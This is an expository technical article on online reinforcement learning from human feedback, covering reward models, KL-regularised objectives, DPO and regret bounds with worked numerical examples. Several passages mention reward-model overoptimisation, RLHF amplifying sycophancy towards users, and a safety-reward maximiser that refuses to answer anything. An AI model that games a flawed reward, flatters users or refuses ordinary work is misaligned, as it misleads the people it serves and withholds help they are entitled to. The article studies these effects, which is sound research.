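# Regret bounds for online reinforcement learning from human feedback with imperfect reward models

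## Online RLHF, flawed reward models and the meaning of regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from thousands of these choices to score any answer, and further training then shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers use RLHF because people can fairly easily recognise the better of two answers, even though a good answer is hard to define in a formula.

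A reward model's scores are only estimates of what people want. Where they are too high, training steers the language model towards bad answers, and can keep doing so until someone corrects the scores. In online RLHF, labellers keep comparing new answers during training, which may correct these errors. Theorists use regret to measure how much quality the model loses along the way.

### From a fixed dataset to repeated rounds

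A model's policy maps each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. RLHF starts from a reference policy, the model before RLHF. In offline RLHF, developers sample responses from the reference policy and collect all the comparisons before fitting a reward model, then train the policy against that reward model. Most pipelines still work this way, according to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

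The online version repeats the cycle. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the learner starts each round by computing new policies from all the comparisons so far. It then draws a batch of prompts and samples two responses to each. Labellers say which response they prefer, and the learner adds the new comparisons to the old ones. The two responses may come from different policies. In the paper's algorithm, one policy is the learner's best guess so far, and the other serves only to make the comparison more informative.

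Rounds can be long or short. Xiong and colleagues note that the teams behind Claude and LLaMA 2 typically iterated weekly, with crowdworkers comparing the latest model's answers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The Google DeepMind team also tried an intermediate scheme, "periodic" RLHF, which retrains both models from their starting points after every 400 such batches.

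Online RLHF repeats the cycle because training changes the policy. The first reward model is fitted only to the starting model's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the trained policy produces different responses, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. The scores it gives can keep rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls, which is known as overoptimisation. New comparisons provide labels for the responses the policy now gives.

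Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a version of this advantage in an idealised setting where the best policy depends linearly on known features of the response. If each round contains enough comparisons, the online learner's error shrinks by a constant factor per round. If a learner has only n comparisons from the starting model, its error cannot fall faster than 1/√n in the worst case.

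Experiments by Asghari and colleagues point in the same direction. Their best online method, which also picks the response pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF with 200,000. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The simulator was much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models being trained, which made its choices harder for them to imitate, but it is still unknown how much of the tenfold saving would remain with human labellers.

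### Preferences, rewards and the KL penalty

Theorists usually treat online RLHF as a contextual bandit. In each round, a prompt x arrives from a fixed distribution, and the learner chooses two responses and observes only which one was preferred. In an ordinary contextual bandit, it would choose one response y and observe a numerical reward. In both cases, the learner's choices don't affect which prompt comes next.

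To connect labels with quality, most of the theory assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has a true reward r(x, y), a number between 0 and some maximum R that the learner never observes, and people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the difference is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 3. The standard way to fit a reward model is maximum likelihood, in which the learner picks the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable, out of those it can represent.

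Labels under this model are noisy even when the labellers do their job perfectly. They also carry information only about differences in reward. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* that adding the same constant to every reward changes no preference probability, so no number of comparisons can determine the constant. This is harmless because the best policy does not depend on it.

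The model excludes some preferences that real groups of people may have, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, also analyse a general preference model that allows such cycles. The objective it needs, a game between two policies, is more complicated than the one used when there is a true reward.

That objective is the regularised value J, a policy's expected true reward minus a charge for departing from the reference policy:

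$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p, q) is the sum over responses of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), averaged over prompts. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Many papers use η = 1/β instead, so that a large η means a weak penalty. (The letters are not standard: Xiong and colleagues write η for the quantity called β here.)

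Without the penalty the best policy would give the single highest-scoring response every time. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety, whose pure maximiser tends to refuse to answer anything. With the penalty, the best policy spreads its probability. It is the Gibbs policy of the true reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

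where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to all rewards multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, which is why the unidentifiable constant does no harm. A learner that has only an estimated reward can put the estimate into the same formula, and most of the algorithms in this literature do some variant of that.

### An example with three responses

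Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 0.5. The weights exp(r/β) are then e² ≈ 7.389, e ≈ 2.718 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives the best policy, about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Its expected reward is 0.7876 and its penalty is 0.1331, so its J is about 0.654. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so its J is 0.5. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.5 × log 3 ≈ 0.549, so its J is only 0.451.

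Now let the reward model have A and B the wrong way round, with scores of 0.5, 1 and 0. The Gibbs policy of these scores is (0.245, 0.665, 0.090). One could compute its true J directly, but a general identity gives the loss faster and explains a good deal of the later theory. Take the formula for the best policy, apply logarithms and solve for the reward (leaving out the prompt, since there is only one):

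$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Put this into the definition of J for an arbitrary policy π. The reference policy cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is never negative. So J is largest when π equals π\*, where it is β log Z, and every other policy falls short by

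$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*).$$

The left-hand side is the value gap. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the identity in this form in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already treated maximising J as bringing the policy close to the Gibbs policy, with the KL divergence taken in the same direction.

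For the swapped policy, the C terms cancel and the ratio of 0.665 to 0.245 is exactly e, so the KL divergence is 0.665 − 0.245 ≈ 0.4205. The value gap is half of that, about 0.210. Calculating the gap directly gives the same result. Because the reference policy is uniform, swapping A and B leaves the penalty unchanged and lowers only the expected reward. The swap moves 0.4205 of the probability from a response with reward 1 to one with reward 0.5, which lowers the expected reward by about 0.210.

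The swapped policy has a J of about 0.444, below the untrained reference policy's 0.5, so training on this reward model is worse than not training at all. This can't be detected from the reward model's scores alone, because the swapped policy's J computed from those scores equals the best policy's true J.

The regret caused by the flaw depends on β. At β = 0.1, the policy closely follows the reward model's scores, and the same swap causes a regret of 0.493 per round. At β = 5, the regret is only 0.017, but even a perfect reward model would improve on the reference policy by only 0.017. A strong penalty reduces the harm from a bad reward model largely by limiting how much any reward model can change the policy.

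### Cumulative regret

Regret adds up the value gaps of all the policies that the learner uses. If π_t is the policy in round t,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big].$$

A learner that keeps the swapped reward model for 1,000 rounds has a regret of about 210. If it corrects the flaw after 100 rounds and is perfect from then on, its regret stops at 21. A model that never leaves the reference policy accumulates about 154. Because early mistakes stay in the sum permanently, a learner lowers its regret by learning quickly as well as by ending with a good policy.

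These bounds always measure regret against the best policy for the true reward, even if the learner's models are too crude to represent it. Each round involves two responses, but when labels are comparisons, Wang and colleagues count only the regret of the policy that generates the first. Xiong and colleagues likewise ignore the loss from their second, exploratory policy. The regret in these results therefore excludes poor answers shown to labellers only to get a useful comparison.

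Theorists care mainly about how regret grows with T. Linear growth means that the average round never gets better: the learner is still making the same mistake. Growth like √T means that the average gap per round falls like 1/√T, and growth like log T means that it falls like (log T)/T, which is much faster. With all constants set to 1, except for the uncorrected swap, the figures are:

| Growth of regret | Average gap per round | Regret at T = 1,000 | Regret at T = 1,000,000 |
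|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (swap never corrected) | 0.21 | 210 | 210,000 |
| √T | 1/√T | 32 | 1,000 |
| log T | (log T)/T | 7 | 14 |

Regret grows logarithmically when the gap in round t is of order 1/t, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T is roughly log T. Wang and colleagues get their bound by showing that the squared error of the reward estimate shrinks at a rate of about 1/t. Gaps of order 1/√t instead add up to about 2√T.

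The log T rate requires far fewer labels. Reducing the average gap to 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the √T rate in the table and about 650 at the log T rate. More generally, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) state in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that, up to logarithmic factors, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε samples under logarithmic regret, compared with 1/ε² in earlier analyses.

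These comparisons leave out the constants, which can be huge. A bound of 1,000 log T is weaker than a bound of √T until T reaches roughly 390 million. Constants that large are plausible here because some of the proved bounds contain factors that grow exponentially with R or R/β. A better rate therefore doesn't guarantee a better result with the number of preference comparisons people can collect in practice.

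Regret is also hard to measure in practice because computing it requires the true reward, which nobody has when the labellers are human. Experimenters instead treat a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Wolf and colleagues, for instance, used a model with 7 billion parameters to label data for reward models with 70 or 160 million. They then reported the large model's scores, while Asghari and colleagues reported win rates against the starting model. Neither measure is regret as the theorems define it, so experiments can support or undermine the theory only indirectly.

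### Four ways for a reward model to be wrong

A reward model could rank A and B in the wrong order for four different reasons. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind fixes only one of them, a shortage of data, although it can also reveal a bad model that came from elsewhere.

A reward model can be flawed because it was trained on too little data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer A to B only 62% of the time, because the rewards differ by 0.5. After 25 comparisons of the two, there is still about a 10% chance that B has won more often. After 101, the chance is about 0.5%. The comparisons must also involve the right responses, because comparing A with C gives no information about B, however often it is repeated. In the example, if both responses come from the swapped policy, about a third of the pairs compare A with B, so the flawed policy generates the data that would correct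 it. With a real language model, which has an enormous number of possible responses, this may not happen, and much of the theory is about when it does.

Suppose the reward model can only add or subtract points in proportion to length, and that response B is the longest, C the shortest and A in between. No such model can rank A above both of the others, even if A is the best response. More generally, Hong and colleagues note that the best model in a restricted class can keep a systematic error even with unlimited, noise-free data. This problem is called misspecification, and the assumption that rules it out is called realizability. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues assume that the true reward is in the learner's class of reward functions, while Xiong and colleagues assume that it is linear in known features. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and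 colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the best policy is in the learner's class of policies. The remedy for misspecification is a richer class, which needs more data to fit.

**Biased labels.** If labellers systematically prefer B to the better response A, perhaps because B flatters the user, then a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score B above A. More labels from the same people only make the learner more certain of the wrong order. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reward models fitted to infinitely many comparisons and find that a bias towards agreeing with the user remains. They also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests or presses for a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreeing with the user scored higher on average than correcting them. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the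 worst case, any algorithm's regret is at least of the order of the labels' total deviation from the ideal preference probabilities. Adding more sources of labels does not remove that term.

Developers may already have a reward model before they collect any comparisons. Huang and colleagues list models trained on another language, large language models used as judges, and simple rules such as scoring a summary by its overlap with an expert's version. This source reward model may be excellent or useless for the new task, and the learner does not know which. New comparisons don't change the source model, but the learner can use them to estimate its value gap and move to a reward model of its own. If the source model is the one with A and B swapped, the gap is 0.210, and the learner would have done better to start from the reference policy.

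## How each round updates the reward model and the policy

The simplest round of online RLHF adds a single comparison. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm draws one response from the Gibbs policy of the current reward model and the other from the reference policy. After every label, it refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

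### Fitting rewards to comparisons

Suppose the learner has n comparisons, and in comparison i people preferred the response y⁺ to the response y⁻. Maximum likelihood chooses

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where 𝓡 is the class of reward functions that the learner can represent.

In the example with three responses, say people compare A with B 100 times and A wins 62 times. The likelihood is highest when the predicted chance of A winning is 0.62, which means a reward difference of log(62/38) ≈ 0.49, close to the true difference of 0.5. If A won all 100 comparisons, the likelihood would keep rising as the difference grew, so no finite estimate would be best. Theorists avoid this by capping the rewards.

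Each preference label changes the reward model in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite label. If the model gives response A a 95% chance of being preferred to response B, a label favoring A raises A's reward relative to B's with a gradient of 0.05, while a label favoring B lowers it with a gradient of 0.95.

The constant that comparisons leave undetermined can differ from prompt to prompt. The learner could add 3 to every score for one prompt and subtract 10 from every score for another without changing the likelihood or the Gibbs policy. So a higher score on a different prompt doesn't mean a better answer. Xiong and colleagues mention that the constant is commonly set by shifting the scores so that the reference policy has an average reward of zero.

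### How accurate the fit is

Xiong and colleagues use an error bound for rewards that are linear in d known features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). Let D be the true reward difference in a past comparison and D̂ the fitted one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat D_i-D_i\big)^2\ \le\ C\left(\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}+\lambda B^2\right),\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}}.$$

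Here B is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector θ, the feature vectors have length at most 1, λ is a regularisation constant and C is an unspecified number. The right-hand side does not contain n, so the total squared error stays bounded however many comparisons there are, and the average per comparison falls like 1/n.

The bound covers only pairs like those in the data. For a new pair with feature difference z, the error is at most the square root of the right-hand side times an uncertainty factor √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where the matrix Σ adds up the feature differences of past pairs. If A, B and C each have their own feature and λ = 1, the uncertainty factor is 1.41 for every pair before any data. After 100 comparisons of A with B, it falls to 0.10 for A against B but only to 1.23 for A against C. More comparisons of A with B would never bring the factor for A against C below 1.22.

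Wu and colleagues generalise this factor to nonlinear reward models. They measure how much two reward functions can differ in their predictions for a new pair when the functions nearly agree on the reward differences in all past pairs.

### From rewards to a policy

The policy update is a single formula, but its factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for a language model. Xiong and colleagues therefore assume an oracle that returns the Gibbs policy and then discuss ways to approximate it. The traditional method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model to maximise the estimated reward minus the KL penalty.

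Another way is to sample from the reference policy and keep each response with a probability that rises with its score. This is exact but very slow. In an example from the paper, the best response scores 1 point more than a typical one and β is 0.1, so the learner keeps about one sample in 22,000. If the learner instead moves through 11 intermediate policies, each with a slightly weaker penalty than the one before, it keeps about 40% of samples at each step.

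Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023, which removes the separate reward model. It uses the rearranged Gibbs formula from the derivation of the value gap:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Every policy is thus the Gibbs policy of some reward function, known up to a constant for each prompt. When the learner substitutes this expression into the likelihood, log Z(x) cancels, and the fit becomes a search over policies:

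$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

If the policies DPO searches over correspond exactly to the rewards in 𝓡, DPO yields the same policy as fitting a reward model and then computing its Gibbs policy. With 62 wins for A out of 100 and a uniform reference policy, DPO makes A more likely than B by a factor of (62/38)^(1/β). For β = 0.5 that is 2.66, close to the ideal 2.72. A small β magnifies sampling error. At β = 0.1, the factor is 134 with 62 wins but about 1,880 with 68.

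Xiong and colleagues see an advantage in keeping the reward model separate, because the number of comparisons the learner needs then depends on how complicated the reward is. A small model may be enough to judge politeness or sentiment.

### Iterative DPO

The online version repeats the DPO fit on a growing dataset. Xiong and colleagues keep the original reference policy throughout. Other methods reset it to the latest policy after each round, which changes the objective. If the reward estimate r stays the same for k rounds, the resets multiply the original reference probabilities by exp(kr/β), which is equivalent to reducing the penalty from β to β/k.

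The main experiment gave offline and iterative DPO about the same number of comparisons. Offline DPO trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 77,000 comparisons from a fixed dataset. The iterative version started with 25,000 of these and collected 52,000 new ones over three rounds. A 13-billion-parameter reward model labeled all the comparisons and also scored the results. Iterative DPO reached an average score of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO and 0.27 for a model fine-tuned only on preferred answers.

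Most of this gain may not need new labels, though. Xiong and colleagues also fitted a reward model to the fixed dataset and used it to label fresh responses while moving in steps towards the Gibbs policy. This stepwise method reached 2.59 without further labels from the 13-billion-parameter model. The gap between the methods was slightly larger when GPT-4 judged them on 100 prompts. Against offline DPO, the iterative version scored 65% and the stepwise method 57%, counting ties as half a win.

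### Large batches

Iterative DPO updates the policy only a few times. Xiong and colleagues prove results for both large batches and single labels in the linear setting. If the learner updates after every label and chooses informative second responses, its regret is at most of order d√T/γ, up to logarithmic factors, and the average gap falls to ε after about d²/(γ²ε²) labels. A learner with batches of d/(γ²ε²) labels needs about d log d rounds, so it uses the same total number of labels up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, with the constants set to 1, the batch learner needs 36 rounds of about 26,000 labels each.

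The batched guarantee is weaker in one respect because it ensures only that at least one of the policies is within about ε of the best, and the learner has to use a validation set to find it.

Batching also increases regret, counted per comparison, because the policy doesn't improve within a batch. With three equal batches, a third of all comparisons use the starting policy, so regret grows linearly with T. Batches that double in size avoid most of this increase. If the gap would be 1/n after n comparisons, a batch that starts at n and collects n more adds 1 to the regret. The total is then log₂ T, which is 1.44 times the ln T regret from updating after every comparison. If the gap shrinks like 1/√n, doubling increases regret by about 21%. Both figures assume that batched comparisons are as informative as those from a constantly updated policy.

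### Updating without the old data

Frequent updates require more computation. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, estimate that refitting the reward model in round t takes time of order t log t, because the optimiser has to go through all t comparisons about log t times. The learner also has to store all the comparisons.

Their alternative uses each comparison once and then discards it. The combined loss on past labels is close to a quadratic function, so the learner can summarise it with the current weights θ and a d × d matrix H that accumulates the curvature. When a comparison arrives with feature difference z and label y (1 if the first response won, 0 otherwise), the update is

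$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-s\,H^{-1}\big(\sigma(z\cdot\theta)-y\big)\,z,$$

where s is a step size. If necessary, the learner then moves θ back into the allowed range. Time and memory per round stay constant as the data grow.

Reducing computation this way does not worsen the proved regret rate. Li and colleagues obtain regret of order d√(κT), up to logarithmic factors, where κ is one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve within the allowed range. An earlier analysis of refitting gave a rate of dκ√T. Li and colleagues define regret without a KL penalty and average it over both responses. *Generalized Linear Bandits* proves nearly optimal regret for a wider family of bandit problems, using updates that take constant computation per round.

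These guarantees require fixed features, which for a language model means training only the last layer of the reward model. Even then, with 4,096 features, H has nearly 17 million entries, so the experiments approximate it. On 6,400 actively chosen comparisons, the one-pass method trained the reward model in about a third of the time the standard fit took, with no clear change in accuracy. With Llama-3-8B, it took 1,489 seconds compared with 4,982, and its accuracy was 70.4% compared with 69.8%. With Qwen2.5-7B, it took 1,325 seconds compared with 4,701, and its accuracy was 67.1% compared with 67.3%.

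### Choosing the second response

Wu and colleagues always draw the second response from the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues do so only if an existing dataset already covers the relevant responses well. Otherwise they use an exploratory policy, chosen to make the comparison with the first policy as uncertain as possible while keeping the KL divergence between the two policies no larger than the suitably scaled uncertainty factor.

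Neural networks have no exact formula for this uncertainty, so developers use substitutes. According to Xiong and colleagues, Claude's developers paired models from different stages of training, and the LLaMA 2 team also varied the sampling temperature. In their own larger experiment, Xiong and colleagues sampled eight responses and used a reward model to choose among them.

The simplest choice is to draw both responses from the current policy. In the three-response example, a learner that has found the best policy would draw two identical responses 51% of the time and learn nothing from comparing them. Language models rarely produce the same long answer twice, so this matters less for them.

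If real users see both responses, the second one must also be good. Li and colleagues choose it by adding its estimated reward to the uncertainty about how it differs from the first. Xiong and colleagues show that their exploratory policy also keeps the average regret of the two responses at order √T.

### Why wide reward gaps make labels uninformative

The choice of second response matters most when rewards are far apart. The slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference z is

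$$\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)=\frac{1}{2+e^{z}+e^{-z}},$$

which is close to e^(−z) for large z. A small error in the estimated preference probability becomes an error in the reward difference that is 1/σ′(z) times as large. After n comparisons of the same pair, the observed win rate has a standard error of √(σ′(z)/n). Dividing by the slope gives a standard error of 1/√(nσ′(z)) for the reward difference. To get that down to 0.1, the learner needs 100/σ′(z) comparisons:

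| True reward difference | Chance that the better response wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 509 |
| 3 | 95% | 2,214 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,042 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

This produces the factors exponential in R, the largest possible difference in reward. For a fixed pair, the number of comparisons needed grows like e^R. The total in Xiong and colleagues' theorem contains 1/γ², the square of such a factor. Li and colleagues' regret bound contains √κ, so the number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to κ.

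Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this scaling to weak comparison responses. Suppose two good responses with rewards 10 and 9 are each compared with a poor response with reward 0. The better one loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the other about once in 8,100, so telling them apart takes a huge number of labels. When the two good responses are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time.

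This hardly matters when rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Wu and colleagues assume. By the calculation in the table, a reward difference of 1 requires only 27% more comparisons than a difference of 0.

### Removing the exponential factor

SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, solves this problem by improving the second response over about R stages. In each stage, a fixed policy called the sampler provides the second response. The first sampler is the reference policy. The learner looks for a policy that beats the sampler about as often as the best policy would. It adds a bonus to the DPO objective for policies whose implied rewards predict a high win rate against the sampler. The learned policy then becomes the sampler for the next stage.

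A learner can make some progress even with a very weak sampler. Suppose the best response beats the sampler's response almost every time. A learner that comes within 10 percentage points of that win rate has found a response that wins about 90% of the time, so its reward is about 2.2 higher than the sampler's. The learner may still be far from the best response, but it has improved by a constant amount, and around R such improvements cover the whole reward range.

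Once the sampler is good, win rates are informative about rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response y is at most 1 point better than the sampler's response y′, then

$$r(y^*)-r(y)\ \le\ 20R\,\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big],$$

where y\* is the best response. The conversion from preferences to rewards now costs a factor of 20R, where earlier analyses had a factor exponential in R.

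The resulting bound on the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R^{7}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^{2}}\right),$$

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates and that preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and both responses. It measures error in reward alone, without the KL penalty, and β must shrink faster than 1/√T. The KL divergence between the reward-maximising policy and the reference policy must also stay bounded.

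R⁷ is still a large factor. With equal constants, it exceeds e^R until R reaches about 21.5, where the worse of two responses could win as rarely as once in two billion comparisons. It drops below e^(2R) at a much smaller R, about 6.6. However, the bound shows that the exponential factor is avoidable, which earlier researchers had doubted.

Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, leaving out part of the bonus because it required slow sampling during training. After three rounds, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploratory version of DPO, and 72.4% for ordinary iterative DPO. The same reward model provided the training labels and the evaluation. On AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark with a different judge, the length-adjusted win rates were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%, respectively.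 The gains are modest, and none of these comparisons varies R, so they don't test the main theoretical claim.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the choice of second response more directly by running iterative DPO with that response drawn from either the current policy or the reference policy. After two rounds, the win rates against the starting model were almost equal, at 87.0% and 86.8%. After three, they were 91.2% and 89.4%. The paper describes a large advantage in average reward for drawing from the current policy, but its table shows the reverse for the third round, with averages of −2.63 for the current policy and −0.02 for the reference policy. This is probably a misprint, because the main results list −0.02 for iterative DPO with almost the same win rate.

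How much the exponential factor matters in practice depends on the task. Xiong and colleagues cite an agreement rate between human labellers of about 70%. If every pair had the same reward difference and labellers followed the Bradley-Terry model, that rate would imply a difference of about 1.5, where the model's curve is still fairly steep. The difference can be larger for questions with a single correct answer, because nearly everyone who recognises that answer will prefer it.

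## Optimistic value estimates and square-root regret

An online learner uses its current value estimates to choose which responses people compare next. If it underestimates a good response, it may stop sampling that response and get no new labels to correct the error. Optimistic algorithms avoid this by choosing responses using estimates that are raised where data are scarce.

### How a good response drops out

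Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, with true rewards of 1 and 0.5. The reference policy produces each half the time, and the penalty is weak (β = 0.02). The learner starts with ten comparisons of A with B. A should win about six, but there is a 13% chance that it wins four or fewer. If it wins four, the maximum likelihood estimate of A's reward is 0.41 below that of B's, and the Gibbs policy for that estimate produces A about once in 640 million responses.

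A learner that draws both responses from this policy now compares B with B. Its estimate doesn't change, and each round adds 0.5 to its regret. Averaged over lucky and unlucky runs, regret grows by at least 0.065 per round, so its growth is linear for any realistic number of rounds.

*Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that, for ordinary bandits in general, an algorithm that always picks the option with the best average so far has regret linear in T, where good algorithms get log T on the same problem. Adding confidence intervals of a fixed, narrow width relative to the noise reduces the constant, but regret is still linear.

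With β = 0.5, the learner in this example would have corrected its mistake, because the mistaken policy would still give A 31% of the time. The next section explains how much exploration the penalty supplies by itself. Drawing the second response from the reference policy, as Wu and colleagues do, would also have worked, because that policy gives A half the time.

Drawing from the reference policy helps much less if that policy rarely gives A. Suppose it gives A once in 10,000 responses, again with β = 0.02. The best policy almost always gives A, and the reference policy falls short of it by 0.316. A learner that starts from the reference policy and draws both responses from its current policy has an 82% chance of not seeing A in its first 1,000 comparisons.

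Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, formalize this for online DPO, which refits DPO after every comparison and draws both responses from the current policy. For two responses and any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds has a value gap of at least 1/8. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

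### Acting on a raised estimate

An optimistic learner keeps a confidence set of all reward functions in its class that fit the comparisons within a chosen margin of the best fit. With a suitable margin, the set contains the true reward in all rounds with high probability. All functions in the set must fix the constant that comparisons leave undetermined in the same way, such as by averaging zero under the reference policy.

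For each response, let U be the highest reward that any function in the set gives it and L the lowest. The width w = U − L measures how uncertain the reward is, and the bonus is U minus the best estimate. The learner then uses the Gibbs policy of U.

In the example, fix B's reward at zero. After four wins in ten, the estimate for A is −0.41 with a standard error of 0.65. A bonus of two standard errors raises it to 0.89, so the policy chooses A again. As long as the second response is B, the learner keeps getting new labels, A wins 62% of them, and the estimate recovers. If A's reward really were 0.5 below B's, the raised estimate would fall below zero after roughly 70 comparisons, and the learner would correctly drop A. According to *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025), most optimistic bandit algorithms work this way, trying a worse option only until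 the uncertainty in its estimate is smaller than its gap to the best option.

The proof that optimism limits regret takes two lines. Write J_U for the regularised value computed with U in place of the true reward, and π_t for the policy that maximises it. If the true reward lies in the confidence set, then

$$J(\pi^*)\ \le\ J_U(\pi^*)\ \le\ J_U(\pi_t).$$

The first inequality holds because U is at least as high as the true reward for every response, and the second because π_t is the best policy for U. Now subtract J(π_t). The KL penalty of π_t appears in both J_U(π_t) and J(π_t), so it cancels:

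$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[U(x,y)-r(x,y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[w(x,y)\big].$$

The value gap is thus at most the average interval width over the responses the policy gives. If the interval is symmetric around the estimate, this is twice the average bonus. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) proves this bound for a learner that picks a single best option. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) extends it to Gibbs policies, for learners that observe noisy rewards directly. The bound does not contain β, so it holds however weak the penalty is.

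If an optimistic policy turns out to be bad, it must therefore have sampled responses with wide intervals, and labeling those responses narrows the intervals. It remains to bound how often this can happen.

### Why the widths add up to √T

With K unrelated options and numerical rewards, an option's confidence interval has width of order 1/√n after n tries, so the widths over those tries add up to about 2√n. The total over all options is largest when the learner tries each one T/K times, which gives K × 2√(T/K) = 2√(KT). With logarithmic factors for the confidence level, Foster and Rakhlin get a regret of order √(KT log(KT/δ)), where δ is the chance that the intervals fail. No algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than √(KT) on every problem.

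Random exploration is worse than optimism because the learner keeps trying options it could already have ruled out. For a learner that usually trusts its estimate but sometimes picks an option at random, Foster and Rakhlin's bound is of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With ten options and a million rounds, that is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for optimism, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The √T rate applies to worst-case problems, in which the best options may be almost equally good. If the gaps in value between the best option and the others stay fixed as T grows, the same optimistic algorithm has regret of order log T divided by the gaps.

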